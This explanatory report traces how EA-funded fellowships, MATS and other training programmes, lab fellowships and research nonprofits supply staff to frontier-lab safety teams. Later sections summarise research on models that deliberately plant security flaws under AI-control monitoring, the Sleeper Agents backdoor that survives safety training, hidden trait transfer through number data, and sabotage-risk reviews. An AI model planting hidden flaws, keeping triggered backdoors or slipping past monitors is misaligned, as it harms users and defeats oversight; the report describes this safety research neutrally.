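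These figures are minimums, because the biographies were written at the time of the awards. Several later fellows did research that any frontier lab might want. Brown had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker. Burns wanted to use language to control and interpret models, and Mu was also working on interpretability. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* lists Perez's aim as building systems that can answer questions people cannot. This is close to a central problem in alignment, since people would struggle to check the answers. Tamkin was studying how to understand and guide systems that learn general-purpose representations of the world, and Fort was trying to put deep learning on a scientific footing.

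If all six of them later worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the count including Maddison and Gauthier would be eight of 41, or about 20 per cent. But their later jobs are unconfirmed, and so are those of the other 33. The share in safety roles could be much smaller, because a lab might hire an expert on strategic reasoning just to make its models more capable. A fair count also has to keep all 41 people in the denominator, including any who became professors or started companies.

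### Selecting people or changing their careers?

Labs would have recruited from this group even without Open Philanthropy's help. Of the 41 fellows, 12 were at Berkeley, 11 at Stanford, and four each at MIT and Oxford. At least nine had already spent time in an AI group at Google, Facebook, Amazon, OpenAI or DeepMind.

The fellows were also committed to careers in AI before they applied, and some may not have needed the money. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Bergal (2021) told a mailing list for women in machine learning that students with other funding could apply if the mission and community appealed to them. Such students would probably have finished the same doctorates without the fellowship, but it could still have changed what they worked on, whom they met or which employers they chose.

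More of the later fellows seem to have worked on alignment before they joined, which left the fellowship less to change. Of the 30 biographies published up to 2021, only three use the word "aligned" or "alignment", but seven of the 11 published in 2022 use some form of it. Four members of the last class had worked with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Either alignment had become more popular among strong students or Open Philanthropy had started to prefer people who already worked on it.

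Gleave, one of those four, had a second tie to effective altruism as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from effective altruists' donations. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020) announced his appointment, and Bergal joined the fund at the same time. The other fellows' biographies don't mention the movement, though academic biographies rarely include giving pledges.

All 41 nevertheless have one of the four kinds of tie, because the fellowship itself is EA funding.

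### The comparison that would help

Open Philanthropy could find out whether the fellowship changed careers by comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. These applicants shared the fellows' interest in AI's long-term effects and probably had similar grades and supervisors. Researchers would need to obtain the original rankings and record each person's other funding and where they worked several years after their doctorate.

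Even then, the numbers are small. Suppose that 12 of the 41 fellows took safety jobs at labs, compared with six of the 41 best-ranked applicants who were turned down. The rates would be p₁ = 29 per cent and p₂ = 15 per cent. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it could vary by chance, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

This comes to about 9 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval for the fellowship's effect runs from −3 to +32 points. An apparent doubling of lab safety jobs would therefore be compatible with no effect. If the comparison group had 400 rejected applicants with the same 15 per cent rate, the interval would barely exclude zero, but the group would include lower-ranked applicants who were less like the fellows. A lottery among the finalists would have made the groups more comparable, but not larger.

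### The Century Fellowship

Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship was for people who wanted to improve the long-term future and were early in their careers or had recently changed direction. Anyone could apply, though undergraduates usually had to finish or leave their degrees first. Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship* lists the selection criteria as career stage, commitment to high-impact work, aptitude and ambition. Reviewers mainly judged the applicants rather than their plans, because they expected the plans to change.

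Fellows received at least $100,000 a year for two years, plus $10,000 a year for personal development. They could also get seed money to start an organisation with up to five collaborators. *Announcing Open Phil’s University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships* presented the scheme partly as a way to pay people who ran student groups.

The first Century Fellowship cohort had much closer ties to effective altruism than the AI Fellows did. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* names eight people and puts the cost at about $1.9 million, excluding outside funding. Three had run effective altruism groups, at Oxford, Stanford and Columbia. Five focused mainly on finding talented people or building the movement, including Ashley Lin, who had co-founded a scholarship programme for high-school students. The other three were more interested in AI research, including Hjalmar Wijk,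 who worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. None of the eight biographies mentions a job at a frontier lab.

Fellows who took a salaried job had little financial reason to stay on the fellowship, because Open Philanthropy would only top up their pay to $100,000. In 2016, OpenAI was offering recruits $175,000 before bonuses, so a researcher on a similar salary would have received no top-up.

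Open Philanthropy closed the scheme to applicants in September 2023. It had come to think that shorter grants, or grants for a specific activity, made more sense in almost every case.

### Paying people to retrain

Open Philanthropy also ran a more flexible scheme for individuals. In 2020 it mainly paid for graduate study by people early in their careers, according to Open Philanthropy's *Early-career funding for individuals interested in improving the long-term future* (2020). Open Philanthropy put its 2021 awards at about $1.8 million over two years, and the 2022 awards were about $4.8 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future — Scholarship Support (2022)*. The scheme has since opened to people at any career stage and is now called career development and transition funding.

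Unlike the AI Fellowship, it tries to avoid paying for things people would do anyway, so Coefficient Giving may turn down a strong candidate who has equivalent support elsewhere. Applicants propose their own budget and explain how the activity would help them reduce a catastrophic risk. One example it gives of a suitable applicant is a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants six months to explore work on AI risk, so the money can help people move out of industry as well as into it.

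Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* follows four recipients, who received five grants between them:

| Recipient | Earlier work | What the money supported | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandra Souly | Software engineer at Microsoft | A master's degree in machine learning and a summer of study | UK AI Security Institute |
| Bryce Cai | Co-founder of a computational biology start-up | A move into technical AI safety | SecureBio |
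| Robi Rahman | Chemical engineering | Four months of part-time AI study and internships | Epoch AI, then MIRI |
| Cecil Abungu | Constitutional law | A year of AI governance research, then a doctorate at Cambridge | Research and training in AI governance in Africa |

None of the four went to OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, though two do work that involves the labs. Souly has tested frontier models before release and co-written a paper with Anthropic researchers on poisoned training data. Cai works on biosecurity tests and safeguards that AI companies use.

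The funder chose these four people to advertise the scheme, so they are probably not typical, but their stories suggest that the grants often helped people act on a decision they had already made. Souly had taken BlueDot's course and decided to change careers. Cai had concluded, partly from reading 80,000 Hours, that AI safety was among the most pressing problems he could work on. He estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant, which also left him free to take the internship that became his job. Abungu credits the grant with a larger effect, because without it he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his doctorate.

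### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which was separate from Open Philanthropy, made smaller, more speculative grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Individuals and projects could apply in open rounds. In early 2019, the managers reopened applications for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) reports that they voted independently, then discussed the applications until they agreed on $875,150 for 21 recipients. Its *August 2019* (2019) reports grants of $415,697 to another 13.

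In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021), an outsider, searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum to see how 23 of these grants, from two rounds, had turned out. Six had gone better than expected, five had gone about as well as expected, and six had disappointed or failed. There was too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36 per cent of the money. The share of grants that succeeded could therefore be anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent. Sempere followed up some of the grants with little public information and found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

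Success here meant that the project went well, not that the grantee got a job. Robert Miles, for instance, received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Their average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere couldn't tell whether the videos were leading anyone to become a researcher.

Sempere noticed that people who had already done similar work seemed to do much better with their grants, which is a good reason for a funder to back people with a track record. But those people were also more likely to have continued without the money, so a fund that backs only them may have a high success rate and still change very little.

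### What the funder concluded, and what it offers now

Open Philanthropy's movement-building staff wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that they now spent less time evaluating grants and more time creating new opportunities, partly because their own research suggested that earlier grants had mostly succeeded in recruiting people. Some of that research was unpublished. It also isn't a test of the AI Fellowship, since such a test would need something like the comparison with rejected applicants.

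Coefficient Giving has since judged a set of 28 careers grants by how many high-impact career changes they could produce for a given budget. That measure is more relevant here, though the grants for particular causes were most concentrated in global health. Most of the money went to fellowships and structured placements.

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists no class after 2022. Doctoral students worried about AI risk can instead apply for career development and transition funding, which Coefficient Giving awards on a rolling basis. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving brought in BlueDot to help assess applications for several weeks, but kept the final decisions. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship offered almost the same terms as the AI Fellowship, according to the institute's *PhD Fellows*, but the institute is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders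 the programme.

Coefficient Giving also pays other organisations to find and train people. Its March 2026 call for proposals offered money for fellowships, internships, courses and conferences on catastrophic risks and effective altruism. CSDE, a University of Washington research centre, republished the call as *Coefficient Giving* (2026).

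## How do training programmes and lab fellowships lead to safety jobs?

Training programmes lead to safety jobs mainly by letting senior researchers watch newcomers work for several months. The largest programme, MATS, pairs its fellows with mentors, many of whom work at frontier labs. MATS says about three-quarters of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but there is no reliable figure for how many work at labs. Anthropic has run its own fellowship since 2025 and says more than a third of past fellows have joined the company to work on safety. OpenAI's first fellowship runs from September 2026.

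### How MATS chooses people

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, began in late 2021 with a pilot for about five people, recruited through an early run of the AI Safety Fundamentals course. One of them, the physicist Ryan Kidd, soon joined the staff, has been among the organisation's leaders since 2022 and now co-directs it. He had helped organise the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2017 to 2021. In the early years of MATS, he described the ideal applicant as someone who knew as much about alignment as a graduate of the course, had done technical research and wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks.

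By summer 2026, MATS's selection process had become much more elaborate. About 2,200 people applied and roughly 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis that appears to come from MATS itself. A language model first screened out applicants who were clearly below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest, and the top 600 or so could apply to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted.

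For applicants to the experimental research track, the score was

0.50 R + 0.35 T + 0.15 S

R stands for research skill, T for technical skill and S for soft skills. Half of the technical mark came from machine-learning engineering, and the rest from software engineering and mathematics. MATS also multiplied R by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring field and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

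Suppose a physicist scores 90 for research, 70 for technical skill and 80 for soft skills. A recent graduate who has already worked on alignment scores 70 for research and matches the physicist on the rest. The multiplier cuts the physicist's research score to 54, so the graduate wins by 71.5 points to 63.5. Without it, the physicist would have won easily. The formula favours people who have already worked on AI safety, although it includes no reference to effective altruism.

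Some mentors set their own tests. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has asked applicants to spend ten hours investigating a problem and then present their findings, as Kidd explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Kidd likes such tests because they resemble the job. The people who get in have a median age of 27. About 20 per cent have no bachelor's degree, and about 15 per cent already have a doctorate.

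MATS fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project in Berkeley or London, although the autumn 2026 programme lasts ten. MATS pays them $1,250 a week and provides housing or a housing allowance, meals, computing power and a research manager who keeps the project moving. Their mentor advises on the research itself, and fellows usually aim to produce a paper.

Twelve weeks is often too short to finish a research project, so most fellows stay for an extension of 6 to 12 months. In its review of the spring 2024 extension, MATS reported accepting 36 of 50 applicants. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, which generally came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. About three-quarters of those accepted published their results in some form.

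### Why it works like a long job interview

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that safety teams have money and want to grow but find it extremely hard to hire. Their managers are already stretched. He believed one person on Anthropic's alignment team had 18 people reporting to them. A junior researcher who needs constant help can take up more of a team's time than they save, so managers look for people who can work independently and may soon be able to supervise others.

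A fellowship gives employers better evidence of research ability than an ordinary interview does. A candidate may write excellent code for an hour but be very bad at choosing experiments, or give up when the first one fails. A mentor who meets a fellow every week for 12 weeks sees how they choose experiments and respond to failure. At 40 hours a week, the fellow does 480 hours of research in that time, and the employer can read the resulting paper and ask the mentor about the rest.

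MATS reported that, after its winter 2023–24 programme, mentors thought 41 per cent of the 56 fellows they assessed could get a job offer from a lab's safety team. They thought 77 per cent could be the first author of a paper at a top conference, so in their view research ability alone was often not enough to get an offer.

Some fellows later join the lab where their mentor works. Nina Panickssery worked with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic in summer 2023, wrote a prizewinning paper on steering language models and then joined the company as a research scientist. Dan Valentine, whose mentor was Anthropic's Ethan Perez, also works there. Johannes Treutlein worked with Hubinger in 2022, when Hubinger was still at MIRI, then started a doctorate at Berkeley and joined Anthropic in 2024. Each had a mentor inside the company who could vouch for them, though none of the three says in their MATS testimonials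 that a mentor arranged the job.

Treutlein had also been one of Open Philanthropy's 41 AI Fellows, so it would be hard to credit any one programme with his career. Anthropic lists three other fellows, Perez, Alex Tamkin and Collin Burns, as mentors for safety research. That brings the number of AI Fellows known to have worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic to at least six, or about 15 per cent.

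MATS may be better at finding good researchers than at producing them. Kidd said that people with research experience do much better in the programme on average, and that with the most exceptional fellows "our main job is just to get out of their way". Such people might well have reached a lab without help.

MATS asked alumni in late 2025 what had made the difference, and 123 replied. Better research or technical skills came up 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. In an unsigned analysis, MATS concludes that alumni credit connections and credentials more than skills. That is true only if the CV, connections and reference are counted together, since skills were the most common single answer. Alumni seem to think that MATS made them easier to hire as well as better at research.

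### ARENA, SPAR, AI Safety Camp, LASR Labs and Astra

Several other programmes do some of the same work. ARENA teaches the engineering skills that alignment research requires. SPAR and AI Safety Camp organise part-time research projects, mostly online, while LASR Labs brings small teams to London to work full time on a paper. Kidd recommends ARENA, SPAR, LASR Labs and Astra to people who want to strengthen their CVs before applying to MATS. Naci Cankaya, for example, did research through SPAR and MATS and now works at MIRI.

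Astra is closer to a placement service. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the five-month programme and expects many fellows to join the organisations that supply its mentors. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80 per cent of the first cohort now work full time in AI safety. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among their employers, alongside nonprofits and government institutes, but doesn't give the number at each.

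Astra also has unusually close links to Coefficient Giving, effective altruism's largest funder. Thirteen of the 34 mentors listed for its strategy and governance stream work there, including Claire Zabel and Asya Bergal. A fellow could spend five months with someone who helps decide which safety projects to fund. That could help a young researcher even if they never apply to a lab.

These programmes can't all place their fellows at the same rate. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical safety fellowships in 2026. Kidd cites an estimate that the field grows by about 25 per cent a year, which would add only 250 to 500 jobs to a field of one or two thousand people. Some fellows will be counted more than once because they do several programmes, and others will return to a degree or an old job, but there still seem to be far more trained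 people than new jobs.

### How many alumni work in safety?

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment, but only 49 per cent had a job or internship in the field, and the remaining 29 per cent were doing independent research.

The survey says nothing about the 54 per cent who didn't reply. If q is the share of them who were working on alignment, then the share among all alumni is

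0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × q

The total could range from 36 per cent, if none of the missing people worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who had left the field had less reason to fill in a form about it. If the missing people were half as likely as the respondents to work on alignment, the total would be 57 per cent.

MATS has since published higher figures with less detail. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said it had supported 446 fellows and that about 80 per cent of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Kidd described the 80 per cent as having permanent jobs in safety, but added that some were independent researchers living on grants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* applies the same figure only to people who took part before 2025, which leaves out more recent fellows, who may still be in an extension or looking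 for work.

By September 2026 the total had reached 631 people, and MATS put the share of alumni in AI alignment, transparency and security at 75 per cent. The drop may mean only that the programme has more recent graduates than before, or it could mean that jobs are harder to find. None of these later figures comes with a response rate, so nobody outside MATS can work out bounds like those for 2024.

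### Safety work and lab work

The MATS analysis of the late-2025 survey has a column headed "frontier lab", but it probably doesn't measure current employment at a lab. Across the nine groups of alumni, the column includes about 81 per cent of the 106 respondents. About 95 per cent are listed as working at an AI safety organisation, so most respondents must be in both columns. The "frontier lab" column also includes every respondent from the extension that followed the summer 2025 programme, who would have only just started the extension when the survey went out. The analysis includes a warning that its respondents are mostly engaged and successful alumni.

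MATS's follow-up of the spring 2024 extension is much smaller but easier to interpret. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of the 36 fellows responded. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, apparently six as independent researchers, four as doctoral students and one at a technical safety organisation. Three of the 18 had no job.

Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab. They had visited Google DeepMind's London offices to meet safety researchers and pitch their projects. Although 61 per cent were working full time in safety, MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a lab and succeeded. One person did get a technical job at a lab, but not in safety.

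Five months may be too soon to judge whether the programme leads to safety jobs. Sara Price, whose praise for the extension MATS quotes in its review, is listed as a mentor for Anthropic's 2026 fellows. She either joined the company after the follow-up or was among the 18 people who didn't answer it. Someone who starts a doctorate could take several years to reach a safety job.

A lab job may also involve making models more capable. In the 2024 survey, only one of the 72 respondents reported working on capabilities, while 56 reported working on alignment. Alumni working on capabilities might have been reluctant to tell a safety organisation, and there appears to be a higher share of them in other MATS career data. MATS staff have put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs at 8 to 1, which would make capabilities workers about 11 per cent of the two groups combined.

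Job titles also don't show whether someone's work advances safety or capabilities. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that all safety work is capabilities work to some extent. His example was training models on human feedback, which Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and their colleagues had developed as safety research. It made models better at following instructions, which also made them more useful products. A MATS graduate on a safety team might likewise make models more capable, and one on a capabilities team might occasionally persuade colleagues to be more careful.

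### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship brings much of this process inside the company. The pilot began in March 2025 and had places for only 10 to 15 people. Anthropic designed it mainly to help mid-career technical professionals move into safety research and said that newcomers to the subject were welcome. Its researchers had already completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year.

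The programme now lasts four months instead of six, and more than 200 people have taken part. Applicants go through a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. Fellows then choose from projects that Anthropic's mentors propose, and mostly use publicly available models. They are not employees, but they receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing.

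In one project, fellows trained a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. Alex Cloud, who led the research, had been a MATS fellow in summer 2024 and later got a job at Anthropic. His case shows that people can do Anthropic's fellowship after MATS as well as instead of it.

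Anthropic explicitly links its fellowships to hiring. In its advertisement for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it sought people who would be interested in a full-time role. It guaranteed nobody a job but said that strong performance could show that someone would be a good fit. It also said that over 40 per cent of earlier fellows had received full-time offers. Anthropic's more recent advertisement for economics and policy fellows gives a range of 25 to 50 per cent across previous cohorts, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* repeats that range.

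When Anthropic invited fellowship applications for January 2027, it said that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts had joined it full time to work on AI safety. If that rate held for 200 people, the fellowship would have produced about 70 hires. The actual number could be lower, because the 200 may include people who haven't finished. Either way, the fellowship is a much more direct route to a lab safety team than the 2024 MATS extension.

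Anthropic's fellows may also be better suited to Anthropic than MATS fellows are to labs in general. The company selects them, sets their projects and asks whether they want to work there. Kidd thought it accepted about 2 per cent of applicants, a lower rate than MATS's. Some of the fellows would probably have got a job at the company by applying directly.

### OpenAI's fellowship

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot Safety Fellowship, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get mentors, a monthly stipend and computing support, and are expected to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or dataset (OpenAI, 2026). They don't get access to the company's internal systems, so their mentors can see how well they do research, but not how they would work with OpenAI's own code and unreleased models.

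The timing of OpenAI's fellowship announcement drew some suspicion. It came hours after the *New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). OpenAI almost certainly designed the fellowship before the report appeared, though it could have chosen when to announce it. Whether it hires the fellows will be a better test of its intentions, but that can't be known until the programme ends.

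The table compares the two lab schemes with MATS and Astra.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Organiser's own figure for later jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, often followed by 6–12 months | $1,250 a week, plus housing and meals | 75 per cent of alumni in AI alignment, transparency and security |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Over 80 per cent of the first cohort full time in AI safety |
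| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Over 35 per cent joined Anthropic to work on safety |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months | Monthly, amount unconfirmed | None yet |

### Do the labs' fellowships bypass effective altruism?

A student can now reach Anthropic through its fellowship without any contact with the effective altruism movement. The University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school advertises the fellowship to its students, and its *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or earlier work in machine learning, but they must be interested in reducing the potentially catastrophic consequences of advanced AI. Effective altruists would easily meet that last condition, but so would many people who have never heard of the movement.

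The fellowship has also become less specialised, and its tracks now include machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning as well as safety and security. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* describes the aim as fostering "AI research and engineering talent", whereas the original announcement was about safety research. Engineers who apply for the newer tracks may have little interest in the movement's ideas about AI risk, and some may take jobs outside safety.

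But the companies still rely on much of the same network. Constellation, which runs Astra, manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship and hosts the fellows in Berkeley. OpenAI's fellows can work there too, and applicants send their questions to a Constellation email address. Effective altruism's opportunities board advertised OpenAI's fellowship. Panickssery and Price, both MATS alumni, are among Anthropic's mentors. People who already know the network are more likely to hear about the fellowships and to have references from researchers the selectors trust, but this doesn't mean that the selectors prefer effective altruists.

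Nobody has published figures for how many applicants or fellows have any of the four ties to effective altruism. The labs could ask, but a question about belonging to a movement would look odd on a job application, and successful applicants might play down a connection that had become embarrassing. An anonymous survey after the fellowship would be more informative.

The new schemes will also change what such a survey finds. Suppose two equally able researchers have never taken part in the movement. One joins Anthropic after doing the MATS extension on a Long-Term Future Fund grant. The other joins through Anthropic's own fellowship, on a stipend paid by the company. In the survey, the first would count as having past EA funding and the second as having no tie to EA, even if they do the same work.

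## Which research nonprofits supplied technical safety staff?

MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and Redwood Research have each supplied at least one well-known researcher to a frontier lab's safety team. Confirmed moves from five other groups that do similar work are harder to find. People also move from the labs to the nonprofits. METR, which reviews the labs' safety work, has hired from OpenAI, and critics doubt it can be impartial about companies where its staff have friends and former colleagues.

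### The organisations and their research

Open Philanthropy has supported most of these groups, so their former staff usually count as having worked at an EA-funded organisation. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Organisation | Research | Major funder | Confirmed move to a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Theory of how advanced AI could go wrong | Open Philanthropy | Evan Hubinger to Anthropic, 2023 |
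| CHAI | AI that learns what people want | Open Philanthropy | Rohin Shah to DeepMind, 2020 |
| Ought | Breaking hard questions into steps that people can check | Open Philanthropy | – |
| Redwood Research | Safe use of models that may be untrustworthy | Open Philanthropy | Fabien Roger to Anthropic |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Theory of alignment | – | – |
| METR | Measuring what AI agents can do, and the risks | Many donors, including The Audacious Project | – |
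| Apollo Research | Tests for deception by AI models | Open Philanthropy | – |
| FAR.AI | Finding ways to make AI systems fail | Open Philanthropy | – |

These groups also supply staff to universities and to one another. When CHAI (2020) announced Shah's job at DeepMind, it reported that two other doctoral students were leaving for faculty posts at Princeton and MIT. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Redwood's best-known researchers, is now on METR's technical staff.

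A lab can also use a nonprofit's ideas without hiring its staff. Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that Redwood's work on "AI control" had probably been the most useful outside research for his company. Control means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its users.

Suppose a company has a powerful model it doesn't trust and a weaker one it does. The powerful model writes 1,000 pieces of code, one of which contains a deliberate security flaw, and staff have time to inspect only 20. If they choose at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding the flaw. If the weaker model first scores every piece for suspiciousness, and the flawed one ranks in the top 20 half the time, inspecting those 20 raises their chance to 50 per cent.

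Redwood's researchers worked out how to compare such procedures on both safety and usefulness. Shah said that DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but that Redwood's distinction between trusted and untrusted models had influenced how he thought about monitoring.

### Evan Hubinger, from MIRI to Anthropic

Before he joined MIRI, Hubinger worked with Paul Christiano during an internship at OpenAI that ended in 2019. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he wrote that he had chosen MIRI because it would be the easiest place to continue the same research.

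Hubinger worked on "inner alignment", which concerns whether a model adopts the goal its designers trained it to pursue. A program trained to leave mazes in which the exit is always green might learn to look for exits or for green things, and its designers couldn't tell which until they gave it a maze with a red exit. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, his best-known theoretical paper, considers a more worrying version, in which the model plans its actions in pursuit of the wrong goal.

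MIRI paid Hubinger for three years while he developed these ideas. It kept research private by default, but he and MIRI discussed the policy and agreed that his agenda was a reasonable exception, so he could publish his work. If he had worked in private, Anthropic would have had much less to judge him by.

By the time he moved, the company had also recently collaborated with him on a paper. Whether anyone at MIRI or OpenAI gave him a reference is unknown, but Christiano, who could have given one, had worked closely with Dario Amodei.

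In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, Hubinger (2023) wrote that he found current language models "quite scary" and wanted to be closer to them. His beliefs about AI safety had not changed much. He thought Anthropic was doing some of the best safety research anywhere, but that its capabilities work did harm by increasing competition between labs. He accepted this partly because he was pessimistic, and someone who expects AI to go badly has more reason to take a gamble that could backfire. He was still quite uncertain about the company's strategy.

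Anthropic has not explained why it hired Hubinger, but it may have done so because his background at MIRI suited the work it gave him. Researchers at MIRI had spent years thinking about how safety methods might fail. At Anthropic, he went on to lead a new team, Alignment Stress-Testing, with Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid as its first members. In *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger wrote that the company wanted the team to demonstrate ways in which its own alignment strategies could fail.

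His team's first big project was *Sleeper Agents*, which he discussed with Filan (2024) in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Jared Kaplan had warned Hubinger at the 2023 meeting not to assume that deception would survive training, but in this experiment standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

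MIRI deserves only part of the credit for Anthropic's hiring of Hubinger. He already had contacts at OpenAI and might have taken a permanent lab job in 2019 if MIRI had not existed. In that case, MIRI delayed his move to a lab by three years, though it also gave him time to become a more valuable hire. He remained a research associate at MIRI after he left. His one piece of advice to MIRI was to hire more researchers, because he thought its hiring standards were too high.

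### Rohin Shah, from Berkeley to DeepMind

Shah began his doctorate in 2014 and joined CHAI in his fourth year, after he became convinced that building safe AI was important, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. In an introduction on the EA Forum, Shah writes that he had run the effective altruism groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington. It is unclear whether he ran them before he became interested in AI safety, so they may not have led him to it.

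At CHAI, Shah studied how an AI system could help someone without knowing at the start what that person wanted. A designer who wrote down a goal would probably leave something out, so Shah looked for other sources of information that required little human effort. For example, if a vase is still standing in a busy room, the people who use the room have probably taken care not to knock it over. A robot could infer that they want it intact without being told.

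He also started the Alignment Newsletter, in which he summarised other people's research and gave his opinion of it. This was an unusually good way for a doctoral student to learn the whole field and become known across it. His advisers were Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, prominent AI researchers whom he could ask for references.

His subject was close to Jan Leike's work at DeepMind, and he had both an interest in safety and a machine-learning doctorate, a combination Leike found scarce among candidates. He joined DeepMind as a research scientist and eventually led the team.

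A researcher with the same background might be less sought after there now. Shah told Wiblin that his team has plenty of ideas and finds it harder to put them into practice. A change meant to make Gemini, Google's main AI model, safer can unexpectedly affect its speed, its languages or how well it follows instructions. Over the previous year or two, the team had needed more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it", and relatively fewer who wanted to write a clever paper. That favours experienced software engineers, who are as likely to come from another technology company as from a nonprofit.

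### From the funder to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky helped decide which of these organisations got money before he went to work for a lab. Anthropic hired him in January 2025 without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the move in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* the following month, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. As a "member of technical staff", he worked on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing the risks of powerful models) and on plans for much more advanced AI.

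Karnofsky had thought about these problems for years and had sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, so Anthropic could have wanted him for his experience alone. But he was also married to Anthropic's president and had been its chief executive's housemate, so his hiring is weak evidence about whether an ordinary grantmaker could get a job there. Joe Carlsmith, who announced his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, had no publicly known family connection to Anthropic's leaders.

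### Why nonprofit researchers go to labs

Nonprofits can sometimes match a lab's salaries, but they have nothing comparable to the shares that lab employees receive. METR promises base pay competitive with the top AI labs in its *Careers* page. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. An employee who received $100,000 of shares at the first valuation would have had about $1.6 million at the second, before any dilution from new shares.

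Elizabeth Barnes, who runs METR, says in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at labs, because the labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR's main constraint is recruiting enough excellent researchers and engineers. How many it can hire depends partly on how much money it can raise, and AI companies keep raising their pay.

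Labs also have more computing power and the most capable models, which was Kaplan's reason for studying safety at a company. Outsiders can test a finished model, but they generally can't retrain a private one or watch it develop.

This advantage may be smaller than it looks from outside. Fabien Roger left Redwood to join Ethan Perez's safety team at Anthropic. After a year, he thought he had overestimated how much easier Anthropic would make experiments that a well-funded nonprofit could also run. He also thought he had underestimated the value of the company's data, particularly records of how hundreds of employees used AI to write code. He thought good project ideas mattered more than either, and he planned to work more closely with his old colleagues at Redwood.

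When an experienced researcher leaves a nonprofit, it may also lose someone who could have trained newcomers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that the field has plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. The field loses less if the researcher keeps teaching, as Hubinger did by mentoring MATS fellows while at Anthropic. The labs also have other sources of experienced staff. Many of Anthropic's, including Leike, came from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

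### From the labs to the evaluators

After her time at CHAI and DeepMind, Barnes was an alignment researcher at OpenAI. She left to work on evaluations at ARC, Christiano's nonprofit, and her team there became METR. Tom Cunningham also left OpenAI for METR. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, co-founded another evaluation group, Guidelight.

METR now has considerable access to the companies it studies. In October 2025 it published reviews of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and of OpenAI's safety experiments on an openly released model. A year later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to publish conclusions about evidence that it can't release itself.

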